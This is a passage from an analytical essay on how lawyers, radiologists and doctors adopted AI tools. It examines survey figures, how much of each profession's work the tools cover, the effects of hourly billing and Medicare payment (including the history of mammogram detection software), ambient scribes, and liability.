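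Thomson Reuters' data give a cleaner measure of how many people used AI tools their employers hadn't adopted. In its 2026 survey, 57% of respondents used publicly available tools such as ChatGPT for work, while 40% said their organisation used generative AI. So at least 17% of respondents used public tools at an organisation that, as far as they knew, didn't use generative AI. The total share using tools their employers hadn't adopted is higher if some people at adopting organisations also used their own.

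Few firms had rules for AI use. In 8am's survey, 43% said their firm had no AI policy and no plans for one, and only 9% reported a written policy that the firm actively enforced. More than half said their firm offered no training in responsible use and didn't plan to. Doctors seem more uneasy about using AI tools on their own. In the American Medical Association's survey, 71% were concerned about patient privacy when using AI tools that their institution hadn't provided, compared with 42% for tools that it had.

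Large law firms have moved a long way. In ILTA's 2022 survey, 60% of firms weren't pursuing AI at all. Ambrogi (2026), in *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?*, reports that 94% of the more than 500 firms in the 2026 survey were using or exploring generative AI, up from 80% the year before. Harvey, an AI product for lawyers, was named by 84% of firms with 700 or more lawyers and 22% of those with fewer than 50. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that all 40 large firms that gave it a breakdown of their technology used legal-specific AI in 2025. However, firms could choose which questions to answer, so those without such tools could have skipped that one.

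### Wide use, shallow use

"Using or exploring" covers everything from a firm-wide licence to a partner trying a demonstration. Law360's *Law Firms Embrace AI, But Full Deployment Remains Rare* (2025) reports that most of the adoption ILTA found in 2025 was in pilots. A year later, only Westlaw Advantage (50%) and Microsoft Copilot (52%) were fully deployed among lawyers at half or more of the firms. Ambrogi thinks the Copilot figure refers to the free version that comes with Windows, which any lawyer with a Windows computer has whether or not they use it.

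Thomson Reuters asked professionals when generative AI would become central to their organisation's work. In 2025, 29% expected this within a year, but the share who said it had already happened rose by only three percentage points afterwards. Only 18% of respondents said their organisation measured the return on its AI tools, while 42% said it didn't and 40% didn't know. Most of the organisations that did measure it looked at their own costs and at how many staff used the tools. Far fewer checked whether clients were more satisfied or whether AI had brought in new business.

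Estimates of the time AI saves depend heavily on who is asked. Among 8am's users, 38% said they saved one to five hours a week, 14% six to ten, 5% eleven to fifteen, and 4% sixteen or more. Taking the middle of each band, and 18 hours for the last, gives an average of about 3.6 hours, or 9% of a 40-hour week. Broader studies give less than half of that:

- In a 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark, users of AI chatbots reported saving about 2.8% of their working hours, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025). That is just over an hour a week.
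- Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed a representative sample of Korean workers. They found that 51.8% used generative AI for work and that it cut working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half a week.

Suh and Oh also compared the time people saved with changes in how much they produced, and found almost no connection. Workers mostly took the saved time as leisure on the job. This benefits them but is hard to see in a firm's accounts, which may be one reason so few managers can point to a return.

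Small law firms show a similar pattern. In Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue*, 71% of solo practitioners and 75% of small firms were using AI for legal work, but fewer than a third had increased their revenue with it. Jen Leonard, a consultant, told Law360 that lawyers' use of AI was still mostly "surface level", such as summarising documents or polishing emails.

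### Faster than the personal computer?

According to 8am's report, AI reached most legal practitioners in three years, while such changes used to take decades. *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, by Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which sells the chatbot Claude, makes a similar comparison for the whole workforce. It reports that 40% of US employees used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2023, and that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. Most US homes did not have a personal computer until 20 years after the first mass-market one went on sale in 1981.

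AI has spread quickly partly because it builds on older technologies. A family in 1985 had to spend a large sum on a computer with few obvious uses, whereas a lawyer in 2023 already had a computer and an internet connection and could easily sign up for a free account. Appel and colleagues list AI's ability to run on existing digital equipment among the reasons for its speed. It might be fairer to compare AI with other products that spread over the internet once most people were online, and its lead over those would probably be smaller.

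The measured speed of adoption also depends on the starting date. The share of lawyers using AI rose from one in ten to well over half within about three years of ChatGPT's release. Counted from 2012, when a US judge first approved predictive coding, reaching that level took about 13 years, and there was very little adoption for most of that time. A forecaster in 2018 who relied on the history of the personal computer would have been roughly right for four years and then badly wrong.

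The comparison with computers also covers only adoption, not how much people used the technology. An office worker who got a computer in the 1990s soon used it for much of the day. In 8am's survey, 28% of legal professionals used generative AI daily, and even those daily users may have spent only a few minutes on it.

### How much of the jump is real?

Changes in survey wording explain some of the rise but not most of it. The Census Bureau's new question immediately raised measured adoption among US firms by about seven points, and the American Medical Association's longer list may have added a little. But the share of lawyers using AI in the ABA's survey nearly tripled in one year, a rise of 19 points, which is far too large to be due to chance with about 500 respondents. The Texas figure doubled between two surveys by the same body.

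Respondents may have overstated their use of AI because it is fashionable, as Allen suspects of recent surveys. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) instead studied the annual reports that large US companies file with the SEC, where exaggeration is risky because the law forbids materially misleading statements. A language model, GPT-5-mini, used every paragraph that mentioned AI to score each company from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business). In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, which meant AI in production with an expected financial result. The combined share had been 5% in 2022.

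Even by this strict test, use roughly quadrupled, though it is still far below what surveys of individuals suggest. Two thirds of the companies with deep integration were in the technology sector, and the index includes no law firms, so the study is better evidence about hype in general than about the professions.

Lawyers' attitudes are also evidence that fashion alone doesn't explain the rise in reported AI use. In Law360's survey, the share of the heaviest users who felt positive about AI fell from 73% in 2025 to 51% in 2026, while the number of heavy users grew. People who exaggerated their use to seem modern would probably have exaggerated their enthusiasm too. Part of the fall may reflect reluctant lawyers becoming heavy users.

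Hidden use could distort the figures in the other direction. If lawyers were already quietly using ChatGPT in 2023, the ABA's 11% was too low and the later jump was less sharp than it looks. Some of that surely happened, but 8am's respondents, who were answering about themselves rather than their firms, still reported only 27% in 2024 and 31% in 2025.

That leaves better tools as the main explanation, which fits the evidence on what people use. Among Texas attorneys who used AI, 63% used ChatGPT, while 30% used the most popular legal product. Better tools alone don't explain the delay, since ChatGPT had been free to try for at least a year before most lawyers took it up. Two findings in 8am's data may help explain it. The share of respondents who named lack of knowledge as a significant obstacle fell from 38% to 20% in a year. And among firms that had adopted legal-specific AI, the most common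 reason, given by 52%, was that it had appeared inside software they already used and trusted.

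## Did the early tools do too small a part of the job?

If better tools caused most of the jump in adoption after 2022, a common explanation of what made them better is task coverage, the share of a professional's working hours that a tool can help with. On this view, few lawyers or doctors wanted single-task AI because it helped with so little of their week, while large language models appealed to many of them because they could help with nearly all of it.

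The arithmetic is a single multiplication:

share of all hours saved = share of hours covered × share of those hours saved

Suppose an auditor works 40 hours a week and spends four of them testing ledger entries. A tool that halves the testing time saves 10% × 50% = 5% of the week, or two hours. Even a perfect tool could save only four hours. The savings from several tools add up if the tools cover different hours.

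### Where a lawyer's hours go

To use the formula, a forecaster needs to know how professionals spend their time. In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, Remus and Levy (2017) used bills that law firms sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015 to find this out for lawyers. The 2014 bills totaled $2.31 billion. Most entries carried one of 114 standard task codes, which Remus and Levy grouped into 13 kinds of work.

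At firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, legal analysis and strategy took the largest share of billed hours, 28.5%. Preparing for court and appearing there took 13.9%, and legal writing took 11.4%. Document review, the job that technology-assisted review was built for, took 4.1% at these firms and 3.6% at smaller ones.

That is surprisingly little for work that newspapers had described as employing armies of lawyers. Remus and Levy give two reasons. Their document review category covers only lawsuits and government investigations, so lawyers in other departments do none of it. And for more than a decade clients had been pressing firms to send this work abroad or to contract lawyers, who are hired by the project at much lower rates. The software probably doesn't explain the low figure, because few lawyers used it before a judge approved it in 2012, and document review made up only 6% of the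 hours large firms billed that year.

The 4.1% figure has problems too, because the bills leave out contract lawyers, who did much of the reviewing, and solo practitioners, who make up about 40% of US lawyers. Lawyers also have some freedom in choosing billing codes. Legal research came to only 0.5% of hours, perhaps because clients dislike paying for it and firms bill it as something else. The figures are a reasonable guide to how lawyers at big firms spent their time, but not to how much document review the whole industry did.

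Remus and Levy then grouped the 13 kinds of work by how much software could reduce the hours, and assumed the same saving for all the work in a group.

| Kind of work at the largest firms | Share of hours | Assumed saving | Share of all hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5% |
| Analysis and strategy, drafting, case management, due diligence, research | 39.7% | 19% | 7.5% |
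| Writing, court work, advising clients, finding facts, negotiating and the rest | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8% |

The last column adds up to nearly 14%, which is how much lawyers' hours would fall if every firm adopted every tool at once and the amount of legal work stayed the same. Remus and Levy report 13%, possibly because they used hours from 2014 alone. Because law firms are known for adopting technology slowly, Remus and Levy spread the fall over five years, which makes it about 2.5% a year. That isn't small, given that output per hour across US business had been growing by slightly less than 1.5% a year.

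The assumed savings rest on much weaker evidence than the hours. Remus and Levy chose 85% to avoid understating the effect of the software. The 19% comes from a bank that replaced paper cheques with digital images and reorganised the staff who dealt with problem cheques. The bank then needed 470 people instead of 650, a drop of 28%, and Remus and Levy credited two thirds of that drop to the images. The 5% comes from a study of electronic medical records in 42 medical practices. Nobody had measured how software changed the time lawyers spend on strategy, yet that category accounts for 5.4 of the 13 points, more than document review.

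The estimated saving is lower if we count only the two jobs that machine learning was clearly doing by then. Tools for document review would have saved 3.5% of a big firm's hours and tools for due diligence 0.4%, so a firm that used both everywhere would have saved about 4%. The saving would also have been uneven, because lawyers in their first two years spent 8.5% of their billed time on document review and partners spent 1.1%. Partners, who usually decide what a firm buys, would have saved less than 1% of their own time.

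Remus and Levy asked the right question for a forecaster, but they assumed that firms would adopt the tools within five years. In 2022, five years after they published, only about 10% to 15% of US lawyers reported using AI, so the savings from machine-learning tools can't have been close to the paper's estimate.

### Where a radiologist's hours go

Gans argued against Hinton by claiming that radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis. The claim goes back to *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues, 2013). In autumn 2012, a trained observer followed 14 radiologists at three hospitals in the Vancouver area for a total of about 154 hours and recorded what they did. The radiologists spent 36.4% of the time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, consulting other doctors, teaching and meetings. Other staff interrupted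 them about six times an hour.

Each model handled one question about one kind of scan, so it helped with only some of that 36.4%. Works in Progress reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of radiology models but only a minority of the scans US radiologists read.

Suppose a hospital buys enough tools to cover 20% of its scans, and each tool cuts the reading time of the scans it covers by 30%. With 36% of a radiologist's hours spent reading scans, the tools save 36% × 20% × 30%, or about 2%, of the radiologist's total hours. That is about one hour in a 50-hour week.

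A reader commenting on Works in Progress fairly objected that the 36.4% is a share of a total that includes meals and personal time, as well as teaching and image-guided procedures, which not every radiologist does. Meals shouldn't count as work that AI fails to cover. The published breakdowns allow a rough correction. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) gives 7.1% for personal time and 87.7% for clinical work, and *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day* (Health Imaging) gives 10.9% for image-guided procedures.

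| What counts as the radiologist's working time | Share spent reading images | Hours saved in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the observer recorded | 36% | 2.2% |
| Leaving out personal time | 39% | 2.4% |
| Clinical work only | 42% | 2.5% |
| Clinical work without image-guided procedures | 47% | 2.8% |

The third row removes another 5% or so of the day, probably mostly teaching and meetings. If the observer counted some teaching as clinical work, the true share is a little higher than the table shows.

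Other studies also suggest that 36% is low. Health Imaging's *Interruptions in medical imaging* describes a study in which radiologists spent 52% of their time interpreting scans. *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* reports that radiologists on call spend about 37% of their time on things other than reading images, which leaves 63% for reading. The objection to the 36% is correct, but it hardly changes the conclusion. Even if reading took 80% of a radiologist's time, the saving in the example would be 4.8%, because the tools would still cover only a fifth of the scans.

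The example's 30% is probably far too high. Software that checks for a bleed doesn't excuse the radiologist from looking at the rest of the scan. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) reviews the evidence for each type of tool. Tools that reorder the queue save about 1% of reading time, since radiologists still have to read the same scans. Tools that mark abnormalities save about 5% on X-rays and nothing on other scans, where the time spent dismissing false alarms roughly cancels the time gained. Langlotz puts reading, including procedures, at two thirds of working time. If X-rays took half of that, a hospital using both kinds of tool on every scan would save only a little over 2% of its radiologists' hours.

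Some tools may even make work slower. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* evaluates a tool that prioritised chest X-rays in the UK's National Health Service. Most staff said it had little or no effect on their workload, but three radiologists said it slowed them down because they checked every alarm. One of them guessed that they might report 1,400 X-rays a week with the tool instead of 1,500.

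Langlotz expects much larger savings from newer software, about 33% of radiologists' hours within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. Most of this would come from software that drafts the report, saving 20% of reading time on every kind of scan, and software that clears normal scans without a human reader, removing 50% of mammograms and 40% of X-rays. Many of these inputs are Langlotz's own judgement, and Langlotz thinks the total is nearer the top of the plausible range because few hospitals will adopt everything. But the gap between 2% and 33% exists mostly because a drafting tool helps with every scan, while a bleed detector helps with one question about one type of scan.

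### A little help with many tasks

Large language models should do well on this arithmetic, since almost every professional reads and writes. The best US figures on time saved come from a national survey in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask people who used generative AI in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. In their 2025 paper, *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, users reported saving 5.4% of their hours.

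Slashdot's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* reports that the same research found workers were 33% more productive in each hour they used AI. Dividing 5.4% by 33% suggests that the average user had AI's help for about a sixth of the working week. That is far more than the 4.1% that document review took up at big law firms, though AI saved much less of each hour it was used than the 85% that Remus and Levy assumed for review software.

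Bick, Blandin and Deming found in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that time savings have since grown, from 1.6% of hours in early 2025 to 2.2% in early 2026, averaged over all US workers, including those who don't use AI. In business and financial occupations, which include accountants, they found a rise from 1.5% to 3.2%. These figures rely on workers' own guesses about how long a task would otherwise have taken, so they could easily be off by a good deal.

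Other surveys give similar or smaller numbers. Suh and Oh found that Korean users saved 3.8% of their working time, and put the saving across the whole workforce at 1.4%. About half of the users saved almost no time, a small group saved more than 20%, and a few took longer than before.

These figures don't fit well with the simplest version of the coverage explanation, that a tool's spread depends on the total hours it saves. An LLM user saves roughly 3% to 5% of the week, and review software could have saved a big law firm 3.5% of its hours. If that explanation were right, the two should have spread about equally well.

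A tool can save a firm many hours and still have few users. Imagine a firm of 100 lawyers who each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in total. Document review takes 4% of that, or 160 hours, and ten litigators do all of it. Review software that cuts this time by 85% saves each litigator 13.6 hours a week and the firm 136. A chatbot that saves every lawyer 1.4 hours a week saves the firm 140. The two tools save almost the same amount of time, but only the ten litigators have a use for the review software, while all 100 lawyers could use the chatbot. Adoption surveys count people, so they would show up to ten times as much adoption for the chatbot.

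So coverage affects adoption mainly by determining how many people have any reason to use a tool, which sets the ceiling of the S-curve.

### Does the record fit?

Several parts of the adoption record fit this version of the explanation well. The early legal tools stayed mostly in big firms and hardly spread after 2019, while chatbots also reached solo lawyers. Doctors' use of AI grew most in summarising and writing, which almost every doctor does daily, and much less in diagnosis.

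Newer tools' ability to do more of the job can explain why adoption rose so much, but not why most lawyers waited a year or more after ChatGPT's release.

Radiology is harder to explain. The tools saved radiologists almost no time, but about four in ten US hospitals had some AI for medical imaging by 2022. Presumably many of them weren't trying to save hours. Geisinger's bleed detector, for example, was meant to get urgent scans read sooner, a benefit the formula values at zero.

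Tools that do only a small part of a job can still be widely adopted. Software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms does one narrow task, but by 2010 US clinicians were using it on about 74% of mammograms, according to Works in Progress. Medicare had been paying extra for it since 2001.

Technology-assisted review, by contrast, stayed uncommon even where it could do a large part of the work. Document review takes up a small part of a big firm's hours, but it is most of the cost of discovery in a lawsuit with hundreds of thousands of documents, and the whole job of a contract lawyer hired to review them. In the case Austin described, Remus and Levy's 85% would have cut a planned bill of $140,000 to $235,000 by about $119,000 to $200,000, before the cost of buying and running the software. Half that rate would still have saved about $60,000 to $100,000 before those costs.

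Remus and Levy note that lawyers using early versions of predictive coding had to classify perhaps one or two thousand documents to train the software, so it wasn't worth the trouble for a case with only a few thousand. This explains why many lawyers never used it, but not why most specialists in electronic evidence still hadn't made it their normal method. Corporate lawyers and others in the industry told Remus and Levy that the software had replaced contract lawyers in some parts of document review but not in others, even though reading documents was those lawyers' only job.

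## Did hourly billing and payment rules slow adoption?

Money might explain why lawyers often kept paying people to read documents that software could have sorted. Most law firms bill by the hour, so a firm that finishes a job in half the hours can send only half the bill, and it has to pay for the software as well. A clinic that buys an AI tool has a similar problem if no insurer pays for its use, because it earns nothing extra to cover the cost. On this view, professionals ignored single-task AI, however well it worked, because it would have made them poorer.

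Suppose Marsh & Cole, the invented ten-lawyer firm, reviews contracts for a client who is buying a business. The job takes 20 hours at $300 an hour, so the bill is $6,000. An AI tool that costs $200 per job would cut the work to 12 hours. The table shows what the firm takes in after paying for the tool, under hourly billing and under a fixed fee of $6,000. The last column assumes the firm fills the eight hours saved with another client's work, also at $300 an hour.

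| | Without the tool | With the tool, no other work | With the tool, other work waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly billing | $6,000 | $3,400 | $5,800 |
| Fixed fee | $6,000 | $5,800 | $8,200 |

Under hourly billing, the tool costs a firm $2,600 on this job if it is short of work, but only $200 if it is busy. Under a fixed fee, a busy firm gains $2,200. Hourly billing therefore removes the reason to buy the tool, but it strongly discourages buying it only when the firm is short of work. Lawyers on a contingency fee, who take a share of what the client wins, are in the same position as the fixed-fee firm.

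Most US doctors are in that position too, because insurers usually pay them for each visit or scan, however long it takes. A tool that saves a doctor's time can pay for itself by making room for more patients. Payment rules discourage tools that improve care without saving time. A bleed detector helps the patient whose scan moves up the queue, but the hospital pays for the detector and gets no larger fee for the scan.

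### Medicare and the mammogram software

The strongest evidence that payment drives adoption comes from computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. The FDA approved it in 1998, but by 2001 radiologists were using it on fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms, the routine kind for women without symptoms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

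Congress changed the payment rules in 2000. *The Medicare, Medicaid and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000*, a summary of the law for device makers, describes an extra $15 per mammogram from April 2001 for technology that turned film into the digital images that analysis software needed. By 2003 the extra payment for using the software was $19.13, according to Health Imaging's *AIM*. A clinic that used it on 5,000 Medicare mammograms that year could have collected about $96,000.

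| Year | Screening mammograms read with the software | Whom the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.8% | Medicare patients aged 68 to 89 |
| 2003 | 26.9% | Medicare patients aged 68 to 89 |
| 2004 | 39% | Medicare patients |
| 2008 | 74% | Medicare patients |
| 2012 | At least 83% | Women at clinics in a US research network |

The first two figures come from a study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues that Health Imaging reported. The middle two come from Medicare claims in *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010), and the last comes from Lehman and colleagues. Works in Progress dates the 74% figure to 2010.

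Payment probably caused much of the rise, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Adoption usually starts slowly, and clinics were also switching from film to digital mammography, which made the software easier to use. But the manufacturers lobbied Congress for Medicare coverage and saw it as critical to their early marketing. In 2008, private offices used the software on 81% of screening mammograms and hospitals on 70%. This difference fits a payment effect if the extra fee mattered more to doctors who owned their offices, though the gap is small.

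The software turned out to be a poor purchase. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) summarises a study by Fenton and colleagues of 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted the software during that time. With it, they recalled 32% more women for further tests and carried out 20% more biopsies, but this had no clear effect on the early detection of cancer. For every cancer it marked, the software also marked about 2,000 harmless spots that a radiologist had to consider.

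Those facilities were using an early product, and their radiologists were new to it. Lehman and colleagues therefore looked at 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without the software. They caught 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The software no longer led them to recall more women. It helped them find more cancers that hadn't spread beyond the milk ducts, 1.2 per 1,000 mammograms against 0.9. Doctors disagree about how useful this is, because some of these cancers never become dangerous.

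This study was not randomised, and radiologists may have saved the software for harder cases, so Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without it. These radiologists caught 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. A 2004 trial described in Works in Progress offers a plausible explanation. Specialists using the software found barely half of the cancers in a set of films, while others reading the same films without it found 68%. Many of those using it seemed to take the absence of a mark as a sign that the film was clean.

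The best evidence in the software's favour comes from England, where two people normally read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a trial that randomly assigned 31,057 women at three centres. One reader with the software found about as many cancers as two readers, so the software could have replaced a second reader in England. Most US clinics already used only one reader, so they could gain only if the software made that reader more accurate, and the US studies found that it didn't.

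US clinics kept using the software long after the negative results appeared. Researchers found that 91.4% of facilities with digital mammography used it in 2008 and 92.3% in 2016, according to Radiology Business. They suggest that radiologists found it useful for spotting tiny calcium deposits, and may not have known about the evidence or accepted it. Medicare's extra payment had fallen to about $7 a scan by 2015, though many private insurers paid over $20. The lower payment didn't reduce use, presumably because clinics that already owned the software still made money each time they used it. Lehman and colleagues put the total cost at more than $400 million a year.

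Medicare stopped paying separately for the software in 2017, according to AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?*. It raised the basic fee for a screening mammogram, but by less than the separate payment clinics lost. Works in Progress gives 2018 as the end date, perhaps because Medicare adopted a new code for screening mammograms that January (American College of Radiology, 2018). The facility counts stop in 2016, so they can't show whether clinics dropped the software after the separate payment ended.

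A forecaster could have predicted the rise in adoption from the payment rule without knowing whether the software worked. Treating the high adoption as evidence that the software worked would have been a mistake.

### The billable hour

The argument about hourly billing is harder to test, because no law changed lawyers' fees on a known date. But lawyers' use of AI rose while hourly billing stayed common, which suggests that billing was not the main obstacle. 2Civility's *Nearly Half of Lawyers Think AI Will be Mainstream* reports that 67% of firms in the ABA's 2024 survey still used the billable hour, in a year when lawyers' use of AI nearly tripled.

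The 67% also gives a rough minimum for AI use at hourly firms. In early 2026, 62% of Texas attorneys used AI. If Texas is typical and 67% of lawyers were still at hourly firms, lawyers at other firms could account for at most 33 of those 62 percentage points. The remaining 29 points would have to come from hourly firms, so at least 43% of their lawyers would have used AI. In 2022, 10% to 15% of all US lawyers did.

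In-house lawyers offer another comparison, because they earn a salary and don't bill by the hour. If hourly billing held law firms back, company legal departments should be well ahead of them in adopting AI. In its 2026 survey, Thomson Reuters found a small gap, and none in tax.

| Type of work | Firms using generative AI | Company departments using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 41% | 47% |
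| Tax | 34% | 34% |

The survey's 1,514 respondents came from six kinds of organisation, so a six-point difference could easily be chance. It could also have another cause, such as companies buying a general assistant for all their staff, including lawyers. The comparison is consistent with hourly billing having a small effect, but not a large one.

Before 2022, large law firms that work for big companies were the heaviest users of AI, even though they depend most on hourly billing. This is the opposite of what we would expect if hourly billing slowed adoption. Solo lawyers often charge a fixed fee for a will or take a share of an injury claim, but none of those in the ABA's 2022 survey reported using AI. The main reason is probably that the early tools suited jobs with thousands of documents.

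Firms that sue large companies on a contingency fee would be a better test. They can receive huge numbers of documents from the other side, and they bear the cost of every hour spent reading them. If they took up technology-assisted review much earlier than the companies' lawyers did, that would be good evidence that hourly billing slowed adoption. A survey of lawyers' fees and software could show whether they did.

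Firms also had fewer hours to lose to software than the argument assumes, because clients had already pushed much of the document review abroad or to contract lawyers. Hourly billing still gave firms no reason to replace the contract lawyers with software, which may partly explain Austin's example of 15 people reading 225,000 documents.

A better version of the argument depends on which hours a tool saves. Technology-assisted review and contract analysis mostly cut work that firms could bill for. Large language models also help with work that clients don't pay for, such as the articles and bids at Weightmans, where saving time doesn't reduce the firm's revenue. In Thomson Reuters' survey, 80% of the legal professionals who used generative AI used it for legal research. Research barely appeared in the bills that Remus and Levy studied, so lawyers may do a lot of it without charging. If so,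 they gain by doing it faster.

This can't be the full explanation, because 74% of the same users also used generative AI for document review, which firms do bill for. Busy firms may have had other work to fill the time saved.

Hourly billing could still limit how much lawyers use AI, especially if clients don't insist on it. About two thirds of the corporate respondents in the Thomson Reuters survey thought their outside firms should use AI, but fewer than a fifth required it in their guidelines or requests for bids. About 41% of law firm respondents had heard from some clients that they should use AI and from others that they shouldn't. The chief legal officer of one US company said that firms were reluctant to use it, adding, "I think they are threatened by it." Clients who pay by the hour benefit from smaller bills, so this is one side's view. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to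 both law firms and their clients, warns that AI could be an existential threat to firms that depend on hourly billing.

### Ambient scribes

Ambient scribes are a useful test of whether payment rules slow the adoption of AI in medicine, because doctors have taken them up even though insurers don't pay extra for their use. A scribe records and transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, then uses a large language model to draft the visit note, which the doctor corrects and signs.

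Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, divide medical AI by how clinics pay for it. A clinic can bill an insurer each time it uses a tool that counts as medical care, such as the AI eye test for diabetic damage, but it pays for ordinary software, such as an AI scribe, from its technology budget. Jain and colleagues argue that these budgets are far too small for what AI companies hope to sell. They estimate that the US spends about $46 billion a year on health information technology, including equipment, security and staff. One of the two lead authors works for a venture capital firm and so knows this problem from the investors' side.

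A clinic can recover the cost of an AI scribe in several ways. If it already pays people to take notes during visits, it can spend that money on the software instead. Doctors who do less paperwork may also be less exhausted and less likely to leave, which saves the cost of replacing them. Otherwise, the return depends on what doctors do with the time they save. If a doctor has 20 visits a day and the scribe saves one minute on each, there is room for roughly one more visit a day. At $100 a visit and 200 working days a year, the extra visits bring in $20,000 a year. If the doctor goes home 20 minutes earlier instead, the clinic gets no extra revenue, though the doctor may be happier.

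The minute saved is an assumption, and the true figure depends on how carefully the doctor checks the draft. Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, argues that once AI makes text easy to produce, checking it becomes the main constraint on the work. This applies strongly to a medical note, because the doctor who signs it is responsible for what it says.

A scribe can also raise income without saving any time. US insurers pay more for a complicated visit than for a simple one, and the note has to justify the higher code. A scribe that writes down everything a patient mentions may justify a higher code more often. If this happened in one visit in ten and added $40 each time, the doctor in the example would bring in another $16,000 a year. Some of that would be payment for work that doctors had done but not recorded, and some could be upcoding, or billing for a more serious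 case than the patient had. The record of a visit looks much the same either way.

Jain and colleagues list better billing documentation among the benefits that clinics use to justify paying for scribes, but they don't measure its effect. Their warning about upcoding concerns tools that suggest billing codes, whose makers may take a share of any extra revenue. That share gives them a clear reason to suggest higher codes. Scribe companies that charge a flat fee per doctor have less reason to, although their customers may still like the higher income.

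It is uncertain how far AI scribes have spread, because the American Medical Association's survey doesn't ask about them separately. In 2026 about three in ten respondents used AI for visit notes and similar paperwork, but that includes other software. This is still a large share for tools that bring in no payment of their own, given that in 2023 few doctors were using the AI procedures that had billing codes.

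Between 2024 and 2026, doctors took up AI for summarising medical research faster than for writing notes. A doctor can summarise research with a free chatbot, while an AI scribe, which writes notes, usually needs a licence and a clinic willing to pay for it. The lack of payment may therefore have slowed the adoption of scribes somewhat, but it didn't stop it.

### When payment decides adoption

Insurer payment matters most when a tool costs the buyer money and gives the buyer little in return. US mammogram software is the clearest example. It added to radiologists' work without measurably improving accuracy, so the fee insurers paid for its use was one of the few solid reasons to buy it. A good tool can have the same problem if most of its benefit goes to patients. For such tools, a forecaster should look closely at what insurers have agreed to pay and when payment starts, since both are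 usually public in advance.

A billing code alone isn't enough for wide adoption. The eye test and coronary plaque analysis both became billable in January 2021, but only the eye test had a standard Medicare price, and by mid-2023 it had more than three times as many claims. Private insurers paid about 2.8 times as much for the eye test as Medicare did, according to Jain and colleagues, so what a clinic earns from a code also depends on its patients' insurance. The comparison suggests that payment can affect which tools are widely used, though two procedures are too few to prove that the price made the difference.

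*Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes the spread of mammogram software to Medicare's extra payment and considers it highly unlikely that insurers will pay extra for AI in radiology again. That forecast is too pessimistic, since software that calculates coronary blood flow from a CT scan has had a billing code since 2018. Extra payment also matters less than the paper suggests, since by 2022 about four in ten US hospitals had some AI for medical imaging, even though most of those tools had no billing code of their own.

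When a tool is cheap and saves its users time or trouble, they adopt it without waiting for payment rules to change. Lawyers ignored predictive coding and later took up chatbots under the same hourly billing, and doctors took up AI for their notes under the same fees per visit. Payment may still affect how they use the time they save. A salaried company lawyer can spend it on the next problem and a doctor can see another patient, but a lawyer who bills by the hour at a firm short of work has a reason to keep the work slow.

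## Did fear of liability and regulation slow adoption?

A professional might avoid a good tool for fear of being held liable for its mistakes. If a bleed detector and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the patient's family will probably sue the radiologist and the hospital. Regulators could also slow adoption by keeping the most useful software off the market.

### Who answers for a mistake

In all three professions, a licensed person vouches for the finished work. A US lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and law behind it. An audit partner answers for the firm's opinion on a company's accounts, and a radiologist signs the report on a scan. None of them can escape blame by pointing to a junior or software that did the work.

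A doctor's liability depends more on conduct than on results. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), an injured patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and caused the injury by doing so. The standard of care is roughly what a competent doctor would normally do.

Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, use a list of eight situations that legal scholars drew up. The situations differ in whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it. Harm results in four of the eight:

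| What the AI recommends | Right for this patient? | What the doctor does | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Ignores it | Probably |
| Standard care | No | Follows it | Probably not |
| Something unusual | Yes | Ignores it | Probably not |
| Something unusual | No | Follows it | Probably |

Doctors risk liability only when they depart from standard care. A cautious doctor can therefore avoid extra legal risk by using AI only to confirm the usual treatment, but this means ignoring unusual advice from the AI even when it is right.

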